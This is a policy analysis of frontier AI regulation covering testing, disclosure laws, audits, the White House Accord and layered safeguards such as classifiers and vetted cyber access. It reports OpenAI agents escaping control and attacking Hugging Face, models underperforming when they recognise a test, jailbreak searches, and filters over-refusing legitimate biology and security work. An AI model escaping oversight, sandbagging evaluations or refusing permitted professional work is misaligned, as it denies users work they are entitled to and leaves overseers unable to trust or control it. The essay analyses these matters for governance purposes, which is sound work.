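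A rule could also set its scope by number of users. A draft statute that Ball wrote alone includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States. Such a threshold works better for harms that grow with a model's audience than for weapons risks, because a model with a few hundred users could still help one of them build a devastating weapon.

### Testing for the dangerous ability itself

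The most direct approach is to apply the rule to a model after tests show that it can, for example, take over a well-defended network. This would cover a small, efficient model that is dangerous and exempt a large harmless one, regardless of how much computing either had used. Anthropic's framework says it covers models "when they have strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", but its criteria are computing and money, and it leaves a capability threshold for later.

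A rule for dangerous models needs a way to choose which models to test. Suppose two of 2,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Testing all 2,000 would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 1.8 correct ones. If both dangerous models were among the 20 that used the most computing power, testing only those 20 would catch just as many, with about one false alarm. A rule can therefore base the testing requirement on computing power or spending, and base the heavier duties on the test results. It would still miss a dangerous model outside the 20.

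Officials may also want to keep the test secret. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and its questions about weapons could help an attacker. But if the test is secret, a company may spend $100 million on a model without knowing whether it will be allowed to sell it. The company also can't show that the test was faulty or that officials treated a rival's similar model more leniently. Established companies that talk to officials regularly can probably guess the standard, while newcomers can't. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI, set up voluntary reviews, but ARI says the administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

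Most of this unfairness comes from hiding the standard, which officials can publish while keeping the test questions secret. Students sitting an exam know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. A regulator could likewise publish the hazards it tests for, the score that triggers designation and the test's margin of error. It could also give each developer its own result and, if the developer appeals, let a judge examine the questions in private. Anthropic's framework includes some of these protections, since equally capable models would face the same standards and developers could challenge penalties in an expedited court review. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's proposal for specifying preemption in far more detail than its thresholds or methods of measurement.

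### How much harm counts as catastrophic

Developers have to judge their models against a legal definition of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both define this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 1047 had used a lower figure of $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's October draft keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion for its power to block a model, but also requires the risk to be imminent.

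None of these texts attaches a probability to "foreseeable". A one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic is foreseeable in the sense that people have foreseen it, and a court would have to decide whether it is also "material". Probability does matter in the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a developer's precautions are adequate. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the likelihood and size of both, so a very useful model is allowed to carry more risk than a trivial one. That is defensible in principle, but the company that estimates the benefits has a financial interest in releasing the model.

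The single-incident condition excludes much of the harm for which there is evidence. If a model helped criminals break into 100 hospital groups and do $20 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would cause close to $1 billion of damage. The Great American AI Act draft has no such condition, so the total could count under it. Britain's NCSC has found that AI is changing the speed, scale and cost of attacks using known weaknesses, which is more likely to produce many moderate losses than one enormous loss. A prosecutor might argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident, but legislators could settle the question with one sentence in the law.

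The FRONTIER Act also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a legal test of uplift, the help a model adds beyond other sources. Ruling out other foundation models as sources is sensible, because otherwise a developer could excuse its own model by showing that a rival's provides the same information. But the trials in biology suggest that a model may help by assembling public facts into a plan and spotting mistakes in it. The bill does not make clear whether such help counts as "substantially similar" to the scattered facts.

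### Which hazards are on the list

The hazard lists agree on the core and differ at the edges.

| Text | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | CBRN | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | Serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
| FRONTIER Act | CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | Serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
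| Anthropic, June 2026 | Biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Anthropic's October draft, blocking power | Biological | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| ARI | CBRN and explosives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large-scale manipulation |

SB 53's cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the work while human operators made a handful of decisions, so a defence lawyer could argue that the clause doesn't apply. The FRONTIER Act also lists help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", which would cover cases where human hackers use a model as a tool.

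California's law already covered loss of control in 2025, but the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made the issue far more prominent. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, even though the bill already listed evasion of a developer's control. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing models "escaping human oversight" as a reason for binding federal standards. Loss of control fits a narrow rule reasonably well because an escaped model can do the same damage as a criminal and an incident leaves evidence.

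Anthropic includes automated AI research, which injures nobody directly, because it could speed up the other dangers. ARI calls it the capability most likely to make AI development move too fast for any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. ARI also warns that models may reach dangerous thresholds while only their developer is using them, so its blueprint covers internal use as well as public release.

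Both reasons are plausible, but they justify watching automated research more than restricting it. Nobody can measure research speed against a threshold of 50 deaths, and the same automation could produce better safeguards or a cheaper translation tool. A rule that treated fast research as a catastrophe in itself would come close to limiting AI progress in general. If a law required developers to report how much of their research AI was doing, regulators could use the reports to decide when to bring forward the next round of tests for weapons and cyberattack capabilities.

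## Testing, disclosure and independent audit

Once a law covers a developer, someone has to find out whether its model is dangerous and be able to show it. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could help a small criminal gang take over a hospital's network. It starts with a threat scenario, which describes who the attackers are, what they already know and where they would get stuck. It then runs a capability evaluation with the model's safeguards switched off, for instance on a simulated hospital network. Other testers try to get the same help from the version that customers will use. The company uses the results to judge how much risk remains and publishes some of its reasoning, which an outside reviewer may check. Regulators and companies both depend on this work to support their claims about whether a model is dangerous.

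### How a test can mislead

Nobody tests for a danger that the threat scenario leaves out, or for an attacker more skilled than the one it describes.

Evaluators can also stop too soon. Suppose a model completes an attack in 5% of its attempts. A tester who runs it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success at all (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), while an attacker who runs it 100 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. When a tester sees no success in n independent runs, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

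1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task in all ten independent test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failed runs, that upper limit falls to 3%. A small computing budget can also hide a capability. A report that a model failed a test therefore means little unless it gives the number of runs, the computing budget and the tools the model had. A developer eager to release its model has little reason to pay for extra runs.

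Tests that have become too easy, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, no longer distinguish a newly dangerous model from last year's. Bengio and colleagues also warned that models may deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. Testers can make tasks more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or train a copy to perform as well as it can, but none of these methods guarantees an accurate result. California's law treats some deception by models as a reportable incident. It excludes deception in evaluations designed to provoke it, and covers other deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If testers noticed a model hiding its hacking skill in an ordinary capability test, that might meet the definition.

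The version on sale may also differ from the one tested. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers change their models' weights almost weekly. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would set thresholds for when a new version needs a new evaluation. Anthropic would require a new system card when a model is materially more capable than any the company has released before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. A company could avoid this requirement through a series of small updates, none material on its own. Anthropic also wants a risk report every six months, which would reveal the accumulated change, but perhaps months late.

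Testers often measure safeguards separately from capability, but the risk depends on both. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^200). The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and a company may close the attacker's account long before the 200th. The same filter might be enough for a model that gives weak advice but not for one that can take over a network unaided. OpenAI wants federal agencies to judge the systems they use as deployed, with safeguards included. That suits an agency buying software, but it doesn't cover theft, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. A regulator therefore needs results with and without safeguards.

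Someone then has to turn the results into a judgement, which may rest on a few people's opinions, as outside reviewers suspected in the case of Claude Mythos 5.1. Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements because some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

The Institute for Security and Technology worries that developers could stretch the usual grounds for redaction (security, trade secrets and proprietary information) to cover almost anything. It suggests that developers file a complete copy confidentially with a regulator and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic proposes that the public version should let a reader reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. This is a good standard, but only a person who has seen both versions can apply it.

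### When half the alarms are false

Testing only the largest models reduces the number of false alarms, but many can remain. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 4.75 safe ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
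|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 models are dangerous | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| Same, but dangerous models hide their ability half the time | 2.25 | 4.75 | 32% |
| Same as the first row, after flagged models fail a second, independent test | 4.05 | 0.24 | 94% |
| 50 of 100 models are dangerous | 45 | 2.5 | 95% |

In the first case, a law that automatically imposed a fine or a ban after every alarm would penalize more safe models than dangerous ones. The alarm still warrants a response, because it raises the probability of danger from 5% to 49%. If acting too late does nine times as much harm as acting too early, precautions become worthwhile at 10%. Evidence of this quality justifies a short delay while someone repeats the test, but not a permanent ban.

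The second test helps only if its errors differ from the first test's, so it needs new questions and preferably new testers. But requiring two failures also raises the average number of dangerous models missed from 0.5 to 0.95. An agency could reduce that number by continuing to monitor models that fail one test and pass the other.

The last row weakens the case against automatic penalties. If half of the models tested are dangerous, an alarm is nearly always right. The share may soon be that high in cyber tests limited to the newest frontier models, but it probably isn't yet in biology tests. A law that fixed the consequences of an alarm for every hazard would not account for this difference.

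The 90% and 95% figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure how often a test misses dangerous models, evaluators would need a set of models already known to be dangerous, and there is no such set for biological weapons. A court would therefore struggle to decide how much weight to give a failed test. It could much more easily decide whether a company ran the test, told the truth about it and published what the law required. The American state laws base their penalties on this kind of conduct.

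### Disclosure and incident duties

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, but New York's and Illinois's have not yet begun. The figures for the three states come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the EU figures come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024 and its Code of Practice.

| Law | Start | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
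|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 for registration; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
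| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets its capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. If the developer changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any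 assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

The duty to report incidents covers a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy the most capable model in California, and the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until someone was hurt. The act's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that includes thefts resulting in property damage. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days. But it keeps the injury condition for loss of control, so an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might still go unreported.

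California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, while Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The Illinois rule therefore leaves less room for a long internal inquiry before the deadline starts to run.

New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect, aligning it with California's SB 53 but keeping the 72-hour reporting deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul, when she signed the act in December 2025, complained that its broad duties lacked "adequate specificity". According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, each incident report must state whether the incident involved a model in internal use. This disclosure has become more important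 since the July attack, which began inside OpenAI.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, and OpenAI notes that American companies have signed it. The Code gives developers two days to first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach (such as the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

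The penalties differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that revenue. A developer could reasonably treat a fine of that size as a minor expense and worry more about the publicity.

A short deadline is also of little use if nobody agrees on what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

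### Whether disclosure supplies the evidence

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says the state's strategy is to start with structured transparency and build the evidence that future regulation will need. Legislators could then write stricter rules with better knowledge of which risks are real. The strategy depends on companies publishing useful information.

Companies can comply with California's SB 53 without describing their precautions in detail. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, sees no realistic way under the law to make xAI match the detail its competitors provide.

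The law may even encourage vagueness. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company takes on more legal risk with each precise promise it makes. The attorney general would find it much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than a promise to do 100 runs on a named cyber range.

There is little public evidence on compliance. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports of anonymised, combined incident information, starting January 1, 2027. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, sets January 1, 2029 for that state's first report. With so few large developers, officials will find it hard to include useful detail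 without revealing which company they mean. If no incidents are reported under the narrow definition, legislators won't know whether the year was safe or the definition excluded incidents that occurred.

These laws produced little of the evidence that changed the debate in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities itself, AISI tested the model under its own programme, and Epoch AI assembled public benchmark results. Anthropic had also published detailed system cards in 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect. A disclosure law should make the most difference to companies that would otherwise publish little, but xAI's framework suggests that SB 53 has little effect on them.

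Under disclosure rules, a company can no longer quietly drop a commitment, since it must publish and justify any material change, and a false statement now carries a penalty. When a developer rewords a threshold that its models are approaching, as Anthropic did for biology in 2026, outsiders can compare the two versions and read the reason. Legislators need this evidence about how companies behave, but it can't replace test results.

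Better evidence requires a minimum standard for what companies publish. The Great American AI Act draft would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model reports, which Bullock considers a significant improvement on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology wants a fixed list of fields and a set level of detail so that readers can compare companies' results. ARI would have the government set minimum standards for the precautions themselves and publish every framework in one catalogue. Starting with a reporting standard seems safer, because officials can ask every company how many runs it did and what resources the model had before they know how many successes are too many.

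### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit can address some of these weaknesses, depending on what the auditor examines. ARI distinguishes between whether a company follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). A company whose framework promises little can easily pass a compliance audit.

| Design | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner judges | If the findings are bad |
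|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Developer | Compliance | Developer publishes a redacted report; the attorney general can sue over violations |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, among firms licensed by the government | Compliance and adequacy | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Developer; random assignment possible | The developer's own assessment of risk | An agency could seek fines or limits on release |
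| ARI | Government conducts examinations at first; later the developer and the government each choose | Compliance; only the government judges adequacy | Government penalties |
| White House Accord | Developer | Safety of the company's models | No legal penalty |

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees complete versions of everything the developer has published in redacted form, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The audit also covers compliance with the rules on redaction, so an auditor could object that a company had hidden more than it needed to. But the developer can also redact the auditor's report, including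 the copy that goes to the attorney general.

Bullock considers the Illinois provisions well designed but expects them to fail without a capable agency behind them. The developer pays the auditor, so auditors who want the work will compete to be the least demanding. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier models, and gives no agency explicit power to write them. The main remaining check would be the auditor's fear of a lawsuit after a disaster.

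Letting a developer choose its own auditor can make it much more likely to pass with inadequate precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five auditors, each with an independent 20% chance of approving such a developer. If the government assigns one at random, the developer has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can sound out all five and hire one that will approve it, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If the developer chooses one this way, the government assigns one of the other four at random, and both must approve, the chance falls to about 8%.

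The last arrangement resembles the final phase of ARI's plan. In the first phase, government examiners do all the work. In the second, each developer also hires one accredited private firm for each type of risk. In the third, the developer chooses one private firm for each risk and the government assigns another. Work moves to private firms only for risks where an official has certified that enough qualified firms exist, and the government permanently keeps a share of the examinations so that its staff stay competent. A marked difference between two examinations leads to a review. This would expose a lenient auditor more reliably than waiting for an accident.

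ARI would also have developers pay their fees into a fund that the regulator runs, rotate examiners, and cap the share of revenue that an audit firm can earn from one developer. That cap would be hard to set. An audit firm that works only for the five or so frontier developers gets an average of about 20% of its revenue from each, so any lower cap would force it to find other kinds of customers. As private firms take over more of the examining, ARI would make them more liable for negligent work.

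Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and publish their disagreements. An agency could also treat giving an evaluator too little time or access as a violation, which would discourage token reviews. The proposal is stronger than Illinois's in these respects, but it offers random assignment and pooled funding only as options. Anthropic already publishes such risk reports, so the requirement would probably be less of a burden for it than for some of its rivals.

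The draft federal act would have the government license evaluators, revoke licences and write conflict-of-interest rules. Bullock notes that the government could penalise a developer for failing to hire an evaluator or hand over records, but that the draft doesn't clearly require the developer to act on the evaluator's findings. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has signalled that it may fix this.

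Ball proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. He argues that a single regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing bodies could try different methods. His plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards. But the legal protection would remove one reason for developers to be careful, and it would do the most damage where a certifier had been lenient. ARI and Anthropic both reject giving developers immunity in return for compliance, which seems wise while nobody knows how often evaluators miss a dangerous model.

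### Government examiners and missing measurements

Few organisations could do these audits well today. Latham & Watkins observes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore questions whether private firms should do the work. Governments license private assessors when there are too many assessments for their own staff, as with the cloud services that federal agencies use. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the audits themselves. They could start sooner, avoid taking fees from the companies they judge and use classified information about weapons.

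The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, is the obvious candidate to test models. It already tests some before release by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory for the most capable models once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't stop a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, such as when several companies launched models in the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology instead suggests a limited extension, which would give CAISI time to finish without letting it delay a model indefinitely.

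The draft federal act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic offered up to that amount in usage credits for Project Glasswing alone. The Institute for Security and Technology expects CAISI to run short of money for specialists and secure facilities rather than for computing, since running a finished model is fairly cheap. CAISI would have to compete with the developers' salaries and hire many of its experts from them, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon former employees could evaluate their old employers. Bullock says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Even with enough funding, CAISI could do little if the secretary gave its work low priority.

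Even with more staff, a regulator would have to decide what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and CBRN capabilities, let alone loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. This overstates the difficulty for cyberattack, since a regulator could adopt AISI's cyber ranges and the better exploit tests and replace them regularly. The objection is much stronger for biology, where trials are slow and imprecise, and strongest for loss of control, where nobody has agreed on what to measure.

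OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the missing methods with developers and academic researchers. CAISI will need some help from the companies because they employ most of the experts, but a company that helps design the tests could favour ones its own models handle well. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends that CAISI publish its methods, let independent researchers check them and keep the final say itself. It also warns Congress against displacing state laws before the federal methods exist, because developers could then be free of state duties before the federal ones work.

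### The White House Accord

Six companies have meanwhile promised audits voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. They signed on September 29, 2026, and the commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

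The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, noted that a company that misses this deadline faces no penalty. The deadline for minimum standards is January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report on the White House announcement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

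The Accord brings outside auditors into all six companies a year before Illinois requires them, which is a gain if the companies keep their word. But the companies must hire the auditors a month before the standards are due in January. A contract signed in December may settle how much the auditor can see, what it can publish and how long it has, and the developer will have negotiated those terms with a firm that wants its business. The standards could correct this by requiring the companies to reopen the contracts.

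The audits are unlikely to excuse anyone from the Illinois law because they are voluntary. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if that document requires audits at least roughly as strict as its own. That could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force. If it does, standards that the companies helped set for themselves in January could become the legal minimum for the whole industry.

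## Limiting a dangerous capability while leaving the model available

When an audit finds that a model is dangerous, the narrowest response is to keep the model on the market and restrict only the dangerous function. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also draft the hospital's discharge letters, and most customers want it for ordinary work like the letters. Developers already restrict dangerous functions voluntarily, so there is some evidence of how well this works and whom it inconveniences.

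### How the layers work

Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of producing an answer, but trained refusals are unreliable. Developers therefore add classifiers that screen requests and answers, so a user who gets past the refusals must also get past the classifiers.

When a classifier detects a risky request, the developer can block it or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, at its launch in June, passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. Routing makes false alarms less harmful, because a nurse who asks about an antibiotic gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. The developer can therefore use a stricter filter. But routing protects people only while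 the weaker model is below the danger threshold, and the weaker model also improves with each generation.

Developers also monitor accounts for attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss. To support this monitoring, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, and has promised not to train models on it. Identity checks tie each account to a real person or organisation.

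Together, these layers are much stronger than the filter alone. In the earlier example, where the filter stops 99% of harmful requests, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts had an 87% chance of success. If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5), and reaching 87% takes 40 accounts. Identity checks make those accounts harder to get, because the attacker needs 40 convincing identities rather than what may be only 40 email addresses.

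These safeguards run on the developer's own computers, so a thief who copies the model's weights can use the model without them. Developers therefore have to limit which employees and machines can reach the weights, and watch for large data transfers out of their systems. Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, and Anthropic has a classifier for distillation as well. Outsiders can test a filter by sending it requests, but they can't test the protection of the weights without trying to break in, so the public has to trust developers about most of that protection.

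### Attacks stopped and requests refused

In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5's cyber filters kept the model from making any progress on exploits and other offensive tasks. An outside partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known techniques for evading safeguards, and the model complied with none of them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours.

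Searching for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak provides limited reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as three discoveries per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Twenty-five criminals working full time would put in that many hours in a week. The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch people using them.

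The timing of the launch also shows how much depends on the developer's judgement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said the company had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. The last tests may have finished that week, but no law defined how strong the safeguards had to be.

Fable 5's filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the burden can still fall heavily on a few professions. If biologists account for 3% of sessions, a filter can divert all of their sessions while the overall rate stays below 5%. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had adjusted its safeguards to intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity for some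 users. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Fewer interventions help biologists, but a developer can reduce them by making a filter either more accurate or more permissive. A regulator would need the share of attacks stopped before and after the change to tell which happened. Developers can see when they lose customers by refusing too much, but the harm from refusing too little may fall on strangers months later.

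*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a more direct measure of refusals, an internal test of how often OpenAI's models respond to advanced cybersecurity requests, such as joining several exploits together. Daybreak, the company's vetted-access programme, gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. It has two tiers, Blue and Red.

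| Version | Who can use it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Any customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Customers with earlier approval | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organisations approved for Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model completed barely more of these requests without them because its training caused nearly all the refusals. Fable 5 depends more on its filters, and Anthropic made Mythos 5 from the same model by lifting some of them. The test doesn't measure whether the answers were good, and most customers would never make the requests it contains. But professionals who are paid to break into clients' networks make such requests routinely, and the public version refuses almost all of them.

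GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more in which requests it refuses than in skill. It scored higher on one test of writing exploits, but Sol scored higher on a harder exploit-writing test under the standard limits and on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

Safeguards also cost money to run. On some models, Anthropic's biological classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users.

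### Who received the full capability

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. They used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, they found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

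In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Glasswing. It chose mainly those whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, of which the first group had few. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such capabilities. Glasswing had about 200 members, no more than one in a thousand of them.

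Giving limited access to the makers of widely used software is sensible, because a fix from Microsoft protects millions of small firms that never use the model. This approach does not protect badly configured networks or software that a firm wrote for itself.

Finding flaws was much easier than repairing them. By May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, and some had asked the company to slow down. For flaws of all severities, the share was still only about 12% at the end of November. Businesses using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, however, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster because the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The businesses' repairs are a good reason to keep ordinary models available to defenders,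 even if the law restricts the strongest ones.

Vetted access doesn't guarantee good repairs either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws. Both models had the loosened safeguards that approved defenders get. The researchers counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without breaking anything else. Few repairs met that standard. The models often closed some routes and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Six difficult flaws are a harsh test, but the results suggest that defenders will still be short of skilled engineers once they have access to the models.

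Outsiders have had trouble checking Glasswing's results. Anthropic at first bound its partners to confidentiality, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported a month later that the company had relented. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but that reason weakens as the flaws are repaired.

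OpenAI's Daybreak admits more kinds of users and sorts them more finely. An adult with a paid account can apply for Blue after passing an identity check and registering a physical security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own. Only organisations can apply for Red, and the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. Members may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of one widely used operating system, and two in Chrome that the company's researchers reported to Google.

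OpenAI took the same approach to Astra, a model that reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release the model broadly but at first reserve its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers.

### Who should choose the users

Developers currently choose who gets access, sometimes in consultation with the US government. They know their models best and can admit a hospital within days, but they also have commercial interests. A security company with the strongest model has an advantage over a competitor without it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public while they decided whom to admit. OpenAI states that no purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, but one of its criteria is an applicant's ability to strengthen the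 wider field of cybersecurity, which an established company can show more easily than a new one.

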